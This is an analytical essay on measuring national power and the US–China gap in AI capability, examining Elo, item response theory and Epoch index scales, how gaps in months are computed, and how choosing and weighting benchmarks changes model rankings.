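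A forecast built on past conflicts also assumes that the same resources will decide future ones. Gilli raises this objection to Beckley's prediction that the United States will remain the only superpower for decades, arguing that a technological revolution could change which resources matter. China's shrinking workforce counts as a liability today, for example, but it could become an advantage if machines take over much of the work. Beckley replied that the United States already dominated the new industries, with three to six times China's share of value added in artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology, among others, and that China depended more on low-skilled jobs. The point about jobs addresses Gilli's objection, but the point about value added uses a country's present share of an industry to predict who will benefit from it later, which is the inference Gilli questioned.

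### The conflicts that never happened

DOE's training data lack the disputes that weak states avoided by giving way, and this gap affects every test so far. The wars in the data are an unrepresentative sample of the confrontations that could have led to war, which statisticians call a selection effect.

Suppose an index correctly identifies the stronger side in each of 100 confrontations. In 60 of them the sides are badly mismatched, and the stronger would win a war nine times in ten. In the other 40 the sides are close, and the stronger would win six times in ten. The weaker side backs down in 50 of the 60 mismatches and in none of the close cases.

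| | Mismatched | Close | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Weaker side gives way | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wars | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wars the stronger side wins | 9 | 24 | 33 |

The stronger side won 33 of the 50 wars, so a scholar who looked only at wars would conclude that the index fails a third of the time. If all 100 confrontations had led to war, the stronger side would have won 78. It prevailed in 83 of the 100 if giving way counts as losing. The record of wars therefore leaves out most of the influence that power gave the stronger states in this example.

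Selection can also distort comparisons between measures. Governments can see roughly how large a rival's economy is, and a small state will usually fight a much larger one only if it has some offsetting advantage, such as better troops, difficult terrain or a powerful ally. Size will therefore look like a poor predictor in the wars that do happen, because governments took it into account before fighting. A measure of something governments tend to overlook will look better. Part of the net measure's advantage in Beckley's test could have arisen this way, if past governments overestimated the value of large populations. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because states that give way without fighting leave few records.

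The wars that do occur are often ones in which the side that looked weaker had real advantages to offset its disadvantage. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from Marine Corps University, examines the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, and argues that CINC and GDP are too broad to predict the outcomes of particular conflicts. It attributes the results to doctrine, readiness, geopolitical constraints and the ability to project power. In 1904 Russia was larger than Japan by almost any measure, but it had to supply its army in Manchuria along a single railway several thousand miles long, while Japan was fighting close to home.

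In a 1969 lecture that Guzzini recounts, the Swiss political scientist Daniel Frei argued that countries with a common scale of power would not need to fight to find out who was stronger. Frei did not think anyone could measure power objectively, and hoped only that governments might agree on some visible stand-ins for it. If they did, an index built from them would become a poor predictor of wars, because the wars it could have predicted would not take place.

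### Adding up different kinds of power

Some scholars think a better index is not worth looking for because there is nothing for it to measure. The political scientist David Baldwin wrote in 1989 that the idea of one overall international power structure, unrelated to any particular issue, rests on a concept of power that is "virtually meaningless".

The argument depends on whether resources are fungible. An economist can add up a house, a car and shares as wealth because each has a price and the owner can sell one to buy another. The French sociologist Raymond Aron pointed out in 1962 that politics has no such currency. A navy can't be exchanged for a trade agreement at a known rate. The theorist Kenneth Waltz replied in 1990 that economics had also needed theoretical work to clarify its concepts, but Guzzini thought this missed the point. Money measures wealth because people pay for things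 with it, and conceptual work by scholars won't make governments settle their disputes in a common unit of power.

According to Kitchen, adding a state's resources into one total would make sense if states could easily convert one resource into another, or if a single issue dominated international politics, so that analysts could weight each resource by its contribution to that issue. Neither is true, so the weights are arbitrary, and two analysts can produce opposite rankings that are equally defensible.

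Power also depends on the other party, as Dahl's definition implies. American forces that would be decisive against an enemy are of little use in a trade dispute with Canada. Even between rivals, power depends on the setting, and a large lead on an overall index does not show what a navy can safely do in a particular place. On Beckley's figures at the time of the roundtable, China had about 60 percent of America's GDP and 20 percent of its income per person, which gives the United States a lead of more than eight to one on the net measure. But Beckley found that China could temporarily deny the United States control of the sea and air within a few hundred miles of its coast. Shifrinson notes that the United States once felt comfortable sending an aircraft carrier through the Taiwan Strait and has since been looking for ways to defend the region from further away.

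If one state has more of every component of power than another, it comes out ahead whatever weights the analyst chooses. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States had a decisive lead in all the underlying components: economic, military, technological and geopolitical. Guzzini answers that the list of components is itself a choice, and that scholars who added political and ideological power found that the United States fell short. Guzzini adds that resources lose value when others think their use illegitimate, just as a police force that often has to shoot is less powerful than one that seldom needs to. Wohlforth's approach cannot settle a comparison of the United States and China in AI today, because American firms have far more computing power while China has added far more electricity, so the result depends on how each is weighted.

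Defenders of general measures argue that governments need an overall forecast of who would be likely to prevail, because they decide on budgets, alliances and weapons years before they know which disputes they will face. Upsets such as Vietnam and Afghanistan are famous partly because they are unusual. According to Beckley, weaker sides win only about 20 to 30 percent of conflicts, so a forecast that favors the side with more resources will usually be right.

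This is a good answer to anyone who claims that resources don't matter, but a weaker answer to Baldwin, because the 20 to 30 percent comes from military conflicts and he accepts that a measure can work within one issue. The record contains no comparable test of whether the stronger state on CINC or GDP usually gets its way over tariffs, technical standards or votes at the United Nations. The wars do show that some conversion is possible. GDP predicts military victory reasonably well, so states must be able to turn wealth into force if they have enough time. Robert Art, who debated the question with Baldwin in 1999, argued that military power is also fungible, since a state that protects others can use their dependence to win economic concessions. Guzzini thinks that neither Art nor anyone else has really answered Aron and Baldwin. Art's point does seem true of some alliances, but the rate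 at which protection turns into concessions varies by ally and issue, and an index needs a constant rate.

A forecast that is right 70 to 80 percent of the time is also less useful to a government with one rival, because that government sees only one result and will usually know something about the rival that the index leaves out. Kitchen gives the example of a powerful state that cares less about an issue than its weaker opponent does. The powerful state may win the first round and then lose interest, while the opponent keeps coming back. In Vietnam, American officials under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara used enemy body counts and kill ratios as key measures of performance. These figures could be favourable for years without bringing the United States closer to its goals, because the outcome depended on how long each side was willing to keep fighting.

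Kitchen thinks governments still need assessments for immediate policy and long-term planning, but advises them to assess one domain at a time, since the problem of adding unlike things shrinks as the scope narrows. In Kitchen's view, totals have worked best in economic, financial and technological matters, where analysts can easily put a price on the components. They work badly even within the military domain, because analysts cannot easily say how many satellites equal a submarine without first specifying the war. AI falls between these cases. Analysts can add up chips and data centres by price, but a model's ability to write software or find a security flaw has no agreed unit, so the companies and institutes that rank models have had to invent one.

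## How can the same gap be 2.7 percent and eight months?

The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Stanford HAI divided a difference in points by a score whose zero is arbitrary, while CAISI measured the age of the American model that performed like DeepSeek V4 Pro. Measured CAISI's way, the gap in Stanford's data that had "effectively closed" was still about five months.

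### Elo scores and the 2.7 percent

The Elo scores that Arena gives AI models come from a rating that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If A has a score of S_A and B has a score of S_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400)).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1. Players with equal scores each win half the time, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-scoring player's odds of winning by ten.

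On Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better one. Arena then finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the votes. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A lead of 39 points gives odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so voters would prefer Claude about 56 percent of the time.

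Stanford HAI got 2.7 percent by dividing 39 by 1,464. But Elo's formula uses only the difference between scores, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from every score without changing any prediction. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the gap would be 8.4 percent, though voters would still prefer Claude 56 percent of the time. If Arena added 10,000 points instead, the gap would be 0.3 percent. The percentage also shrinks as scores rise, so a 100-point lead is 10 percent when the follower has 1,000 points and 7 percent when it has 1,430.

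Stanford HAI's broader conclusion holds up better than its percentage. In May 2023 the American model led by more than 300 points, which meant voters would choose it at least 85 percent of the time. The fall from there to 56 percent is a real convergence in voter preference. It is weaker evidence of convergence in ability, because many requests are easy for both models. Suppose votes split evenly on the 80 percent of requests that are easy, and the stronger model wins 80 percent of the votes on the rest. It would then win 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 percent of all votes, so a 39-point lead is compatible with a large difference on hard requests.

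Percentages from different scales can also seem to confirm one another. In October 2026 a China Daily article gave both Stanford's 2.7 percent and a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of around 3 percent. The two figures are almost certainly on different scales, because Stanford HAI found that the gap stayed in single digits over the year to March 2026, while Bloomberg Intelligence's gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year to June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

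### The odds of solving a task

CAISI's scores come from item response theory (IRT), a method that educational testers developed to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. In the version it chose, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

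A model solves a task half the time when its capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ. The probability of success follows the same curve as in Elo, with a task in place of the opposing player. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so the ratio of two models' odds on the same task is e^(θ_A − θ_B). Because the difficulty cancels out, one model's advantage over another, measured in odds, is the same on every task.

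CAISI reports capability in points similar to Elo ratings. It describes 200 points as a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task, and its later joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute describes 400 points as a tenfold increase. These descriptions are consistent because a 200-point increase multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

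What 14 times the odds means in practice depends on how hard the task is.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 12% | 11 |
| 5% | 43% | 38 |
| 20% | 78% | 58 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

For the 20 percent row, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 14 gives odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a 78 percent chance. A 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a 20 percent chance to 71 percent. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* wrongly explains 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which would turn 20 percent into 200 percent.

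Each of the two scores has a 95 percent margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, give or take 40, and the multiple is between 11 and 18. That range accounts for chance in the results but not for the possibility that the tasks were the wrong ones.

A gap of this size can look small on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose the weaker model solves half of a benchmark's tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 1 percent of the time, for an average of 45.5 percent. A stronger model with 14 times the odds of solving each task would solve them 99 and 12 percent of the time, for an average of about 56 percent. The gap is only about ten percentage points because most of the tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the two models. This is probably one reason GPT-5.5's lead looks modest on the science test GPQA-Diamond, where the two models scored 96 and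 90 percent. CAISI's formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Where that is false, the multiple of 14 is an average that may fit few actual tasks.

Stanford's method would put CAISI's gap at 57.5 percent (460 divided by 800). That figure would be no more meaningful than 2.7 percent.

### Epoch's scale and its slopes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drops the assumption that all tests separate models equally well. It treats a whole benchmark as one exam question and gives each benchmark two properties, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

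score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model with an ECI equal to the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21.

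| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Unlike a gap in CAISI's points, a gap in ECI points doesn't convert to a single odds ratio, because the slope differs by benchmark. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by e^(0.8), or 2.2, on WeirdML and by e^(2.1), or 8.2, on ARC-AGI. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 data, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, has 151.6. With these slopes, GPT-5.5 would score 74 percent to Kimi K2.6's 62 on WeirdML, and 94 to 79 on ARC-AGI.

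Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark results alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near zero or 100 give little information about a model's capability. It then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Those two numbers are conventions, so a percentage difference in ECI is as arbitrary as one in Arena scores.

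Epoch defines GPT-5's score as 150, but other models' scores can change when Epoch adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in one Epoch data set and 146.5 in a later one, although the model had not changed. Its gap to GPT-5 therefore fell from 5.4 points to 3.5.

Epoch AI gives its headline comparisons in months. It found that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months since January 2026, up from three months in an Epoch estimate of October 2025. The seven-month figure compares countries over several years, while the four-month figure compares open-weight with closed models over about five months,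 so the difference between them does not mean that China caught up by three months.

### Counting the gap in months

The usual time lag, counted back from the present, is called backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that this lag is hard to measure in practice. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the leader has seldom released one that exactly matches the follower's.

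One solution is to find the leader's models that score just above and just below the follower's. A preliminary estimate by scaling01 gave Kimi K3 an ECI of 155.5, which put it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so its lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The higher figure overstates the lag because American developers had not quite reached K3's level with GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lower figure understates it if they had passed that level before releasing GPT-5.4 Pro.

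The same approach can give a wider range. Clark recounts 70 tests of narrow hacking skills run by the UK's AI Security Institute. GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about three months apart.

The alternative is to fit a line through each country's best models over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. By this method scaling01 got 6.1 months, somewhat longer than K3's own lag, probably because the line averages K3 with weaker Chinese models from earlier in the year. The trend-line method uses more data and can show whether the gap is growing, but the result depends on the kind of line the analyst chooses, and a sudden change takes time to show up in the line. CAISI used both methods to reach its estimate of eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed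 about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and CAISI's trend lines for the two countries were also about eight months apart.

The same method converts Stanford's data into months. The best American model on Arena had 1,405 points in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap is a lag of just over five months. This is a rough estimate, because the leader's score did not rise evenly, but it removes more than half of the apparent disagreement between the two institutions. The remaining three months could come from differences in the models or tasks, or from chance.

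Readers can't always convert points to months. Edwards and Emberson give the average gap between open-weight and closed models as eight ECI points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, yet the average lag Edwards and Emberson report is four months. Using OpenAI's pace to convert the gap to months would double their estimate.

The amount of progress in a month also varies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The pace has since risen again. OpenAI's best-known models gained eight points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Less than seven months later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, nearly 16 points above GPT-5.5, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and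 Stewart, 2026). A seven-month lag would be about seven points at the first of these two rates and about 17 at the second. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, giving a median guess that K3 was six months behind and writing that the lag was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now".

A backward-looking lag doesn't measure how far the leader has moved since passing the follower's level. K3's lag in July depended on when American models passed 155.5 points, in February or March. The lag would have been the same whether the best American model in July scored 157 or 200. A follower can therefore be "only five months behind" on the day the leader releases a far stronger model.

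A forward-looking lag accounts for this because it runs until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The best American model in scaling01's comparison was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, with an estimated ECI of 161. Extending the Chinese trend line put a Chinese model at that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90 percent range of about 9 to 14 months. K3's backward-looking lag was therefore about five months, compared with a forward-looking lag of about 11 months for China. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University quoted by China Daily, put the gap at two to three months. These figures can't be compared without knowing which lag each one measures.

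Forward-looking lags are forecasts, and their weakest assumption is that the follower will keep the same pace whatever the leader does. But some of China's progress depends on smuggled American chips and on distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down. That depends on how much Chinese progress would slow with them, and we can't learn that from a lag measured while both countries are going at full speed.

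### Do equal gaps mean equal differences?

The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Its intervals are still comparable, because heating a litre of water from 20 to 30 degrees takes about as much energy as heating it from 30 to 40. Some critics of AI measurement argue that capability scales lack even this property, so nobody can say whether a rise from 130 to 150 is as big an improvement as one from 150 to 170.

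The argument has a mathematical core. Take three models with ECI scores of 130, 150 and 170, so that each is 20 points better than the one before. Now define a new scale, K = 2^((C − 130) / 20), on which the models have scores of 1, 2 and 4. If the analyst converts every benchmark's difficulty in the same way, Epoch's equation becomes

score = K^s / (K^s + K_b^s),

where K_b is the benchmark's converted difficulty and s is 20α_b / ln 2. This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But on the new scale the second improvement is twice as big as the first. No benchmark result can show which scale is right, so whether progress was steady or accelerating depends partly on a convention.

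Elo scores can similarly be converted to another scale. Raising 10 to the power of a model's score divided by 400 gives its "strength", which is zero for a model that always loses. On that scale, Claude Opus 4.6 was 25 percent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026, based on the same votes from which Stanford calculated a 2.7 percent lead.

The psychologist Joel Michell made a related complaint about intelligence testing, that psychologists assume without checking that mental abilities come in equal units. AI researchers can check this more easily, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, because they can run one model on one question many times and observe how often it succeeds. If capability and difficulty combine by subtraction, as in CAISI's formula, the success rates must follow certain rules. For example, if A does at least as well on task 2 as B does on task 1, and B does at least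 as well on task 3 as C does on task 2, then A must do at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 1. Repeated violations would mean that no single scale of this kind fits. Success rates that follow these rules would be evidence of structure, but sampling error can blur the result, and a scale of ratios like K would pass just as well.

A scale that passed would still measure the odds of solving benchmark tasks, and how much those odds matter depends on the user. A hacker who can make 100 attempts unnoticed gains a great deal when a model's success rate rises from 1 percent to 12 percent. A bank that needs software to be right 999 times in 1,000 gains little when the rate rises from 50 percent to 93 percent. CAISI's formula treats the two improvements as equal.

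Benchmark makers also write new tests with current models in mind, which can distort the trend. The speed-up that Epoch found in 2024 roughly coincided with both the arrival of models trained to reason step by step and a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Epoch notes that the length of tasks AI models can complete also grew faster that year. This is some evidence that the speed-up was real, but the task-length measure relies heavily on software tasks and may be distorted in the same way.

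Stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the models, so GPT-5.5 ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's points and on any stretched version of them. The order is doubtful only when scores are close. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, give or take 28, and GPT-5.4 mini 749, give or take 46, so the order of those two could easily be the reverse.

Nearest-model lags also don't depend on the spacing between scores, only on which American models were above and below the follower and when they came out. The claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like an eight-month-old American model is therefore more robust than any percentage. Trend-line lags, forecasts of when China will catch up and claims that progress is accelerating do depend on that spacing, so they share the scale's weakness. The order of the models still depends on the tasks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as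 capable as American models only two months old.

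## How much do the choice and weighting of benchmarks decide the ranking?

DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models including Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI, which ran mostly different tests, put Opus 4.6 well ahead, by 999 points to 800. CAISI published the models' scores on each of its nine benchmarks, so anyone can recompute the comparison by combining the scores differently.

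| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
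| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

### Four averages of one table

A plain average of the nine scores puts Opus 4.6 ahead of V4 Pro by 76.9 to 72.1. But three of the nine benchmarks are mathematics contests, so it gives mathematics a third of the weight and hacking only a ninth. Applying CAISI's equal weighting of its five domains to these percentages widens Opus 4.6's lead to 7.6 points, with scores of 70.7 and 63.1.

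CAISI also named three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include and on which V4 Pro did worse: CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles), PortBench (rewriting a program in another programming language) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). Without them, V4 Pro leads 87.8 to 87.2.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tests, equal weight per domain | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
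| All nine tests, equal weight per test | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Three tests dropped, equal weight per test | 91.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Three tests dropped, equal weight per domain | 88.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 |

V4 Pro leads only if the analyst both drops the three tests and gives mathematics half of the remaining weight. Opus 4.6 still leads if the remaining domains are weighted equally. DeepSeek's report also omits four of the six remaining tests. On the two that both organisations ran, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI's scores average 85 for Opus 4.6 and 82 for V4 Pro.

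Reweighting the tests without dropping any would rarely put V4 Pro ahead. It clearly leads only in mathematics, by less than three points, and it trails by more than ten in cyber, software and abstract reasoning. For V4 Pro to lead overall, mathematics would need about 80 percent of the weight if the other four domains shared the rest equally.

GPT-5.5 scored at least as high as V4 Pro on all nine tests, so it leads under any weighting. But its lead is 20 points under the first rule in the table and 4 under the third. The choice of tests and weights therefore changes the apparent size of the lead in CAISI's comparison, but not which country had the best model.

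Averaging percentages is a choice too. On OTIS-AIME-2025, V4 Pro leads by only five points, 97 percent to 92, but its odds of solving a problem are almost three times as high. On the hacking puzzles, the gap is 14 points, 46 percent to 32, but the higher score less than doubles the odds. Averaging the logarithms of the odds over all nine tests puts the two models almost level, with Opus 4.6's odds about 6 percent higher. Most of the change from the percentage average comes from one mathematics contest on which both models scored close to perfect. CAISI also uses odds, but it fits them task by task and limits mathematics to a fifth of the weight. It finds that Opus 4.6's odds are about three times V4 Pro's.

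### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Developers train models on text from the web, which often includes the questions and answers of public benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. CAISI describes two of its nine benchmarks as held out from the public and uncontaminated: PortBench, which it built itself, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation shows only to a few outside parties. V4 Pro did badly on both. This could be because DeepSeek trained it with public tests in mind, or because it is weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

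However, outsiders have to take private results on trust. When CAISI published its evaluation, it had not yet released a full description of PortBench. It had also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score, which carries a fifth of the total weight, from only some of the tasks. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. That is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests V4 Pro would fail, but it doesn't show that the suite is balanced. An agency that worries about hacking and software would choose tests of those skills anyway, and American developers may have concentrated on the same skills.

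The evaluator's set-up also matters. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, DeepSeek reported a near tie, with 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6. CAISI got 74 and 79, so V4 Pro's score was nearly seven points lower and Opus 4.6's less than two. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, in the software around the model and in the limit on how much text the model may process. To check for errors in how it ran V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond.

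Even among the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on only eight of the 21 with scores for both models. It did best on factual recall, competitive programming and hard mathematics, while Opus 4.6 was better with long documents and on most tasks where the model works as an agent.

### The many ranks of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Counting wins would rank K3 above GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's overall performance still trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

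Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic tasks. None of the 35 tested hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. Moonshot disclosed in footnotes that it had not run every model in the same way. On several coding tests, it ran K3 in its own harness, the software that lets a model run commands and manage a long task, but took the rival models' scores from other organisations that used different harnesses. On one coding test, Fable 5 went into a fallback mode on 35 percent of the tasks, which Moonshot said might have lowered its score.

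Outside evaluators placed K3 anywhere from first to far behind the leaders. On WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models build, K3 came first with 1,678 points to Fable 5's 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. A lead of that size means voters would prefer K3's page about 56 percent of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index", ranked K3 third with a score of 57, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) relied on these two rankings when it judged that K3 exceeded or nearly matched the most advanced models American companies had released.

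UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives models 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome an attacker can achieve is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any program the attacker chooses. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 vulnerabilities, and K3 on none. K3 completed the institutes' 32-step attack on a simulated company network only once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times.

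The institutes based K3's overall hacking estimate on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. They also disabled the safeguards on American models, so the results reflect what those models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. Neither choice explains a result of 0 against 20. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, so it was an advance for open models, though it was still well behind the best closed ones.

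By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from four American companies, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives K3 a score of 44 on a September version of the index, down from 57 in July, although the model was the same. The firm had switched to harder tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 59 to 47 and Fable 5 from 60 to 50.

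K3 was 3 points behind the leader in July and 9 points behind in September. About half of that increase came from changing the tests, because K3 trailed July's leader, Fable 5, by 6 points on the September version. The other half came from the new leader, Fable 5.1, which scored 53. This split is rough because points on the two versions are not the same unit.

### Two indices and two lags

The choice of index also changes how many months behind K3 appears to be and whether Chinese models are forecast to catch up. scaling01's estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months used the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the same method gave 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. Extending the two countries' trends on the Artificial Analysis index puts Chinese models ahead in late 2027, but on Epoch's index the Chinese trend never catches up.

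Much of the difference comes from what each index covers. In July, agentic and coding tests made up 58 percent of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. The preliminary Epoch score drew on contest mathematics, research-level mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles, along with a few agentic tests. K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on research-level mathematics.

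Before Epoch's results came out, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict that it would score 158.3 on Epoch's index, based on how earlier models scored on both. K3 scored 155.5, which is somewhat lower than usual for models with similar Artificial Analysis scores but within the prediction's margin of error.

scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because it takes account of how difficult each benchmark is and relies less on weights that somebody chose by hand. This is a real advantage, but Epoch still decides which benchmarks go into the calculation, and K3's preliminary score depended on which results were available a day or so after its launch. A company choosing a model for office work would probably learn more from the Artificial Analysis index. Someone asking whether China can match American research ability would probably learn more from Epoch's.

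### The order of companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have led the Artificial Analysis index since the summer of 2026, with scores so close that a change of tests can decide which is first. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index on September 4, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month Artificial Analysis replaced two tests that together had 15 percent of the weight, and the two models tied at 53.

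The tie depended on the weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0. Artificial Analysis gives this test a weight of 10 percent. Assuming both models' totals are exactly 53, doubling that weight and shrinking the others in proportion would put GPT-6 Astra ahead by 53.7 to 52.9. Dropping the test would put Fable 5.1 ahead by 53.1 to 52.3.

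On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 58, GPT-6 Astra on 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 55. Artificial Analysis had removed three tests that had carried a quarter of the weight, including SciCode, a scientific programming test on which Fable 5.1 had beaten GPT-6 Astra. In November it regraded every model on a physics test. Its version history lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. The "agents" category carried 25 percent of the weight in January, 34 percent in June and 30 percent in September, and in October a "knowledge work" category weighted at 25 percent replaced it.

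Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA-Diamond because the best models scored too high for the test to tell them apart. Keeping old tests would have made the index steadier but less informative. Still, a company's July and November scores come from different sets of tests, which makes them hard to compare. The firm has since launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale.

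Companies below the top two can move much further. On September 4 Google's best model ranked behind models from six other companies, including the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. On October 27 Google was third, with Gemini 4 Argon scoring 50. In July scaling01 had written that Google was already behind the Chinese developers and that its trend did not look good, a judgment that a new model and a new set of tests overturned in about three months.

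### Training for the test

A developer can raise its place in a ranking by training on the kinds of tasks the ranking uses. Researchers call doing this to excess "benchmaxxing". Clark suspected it in K3 because the model was brittle, which suggested that Moonshot had tuned it for the standard tests and somewhat weakened its general ability. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. One of several explanations scaling01 offers is that the index consists of well-known tasks that developers can easily practise on.

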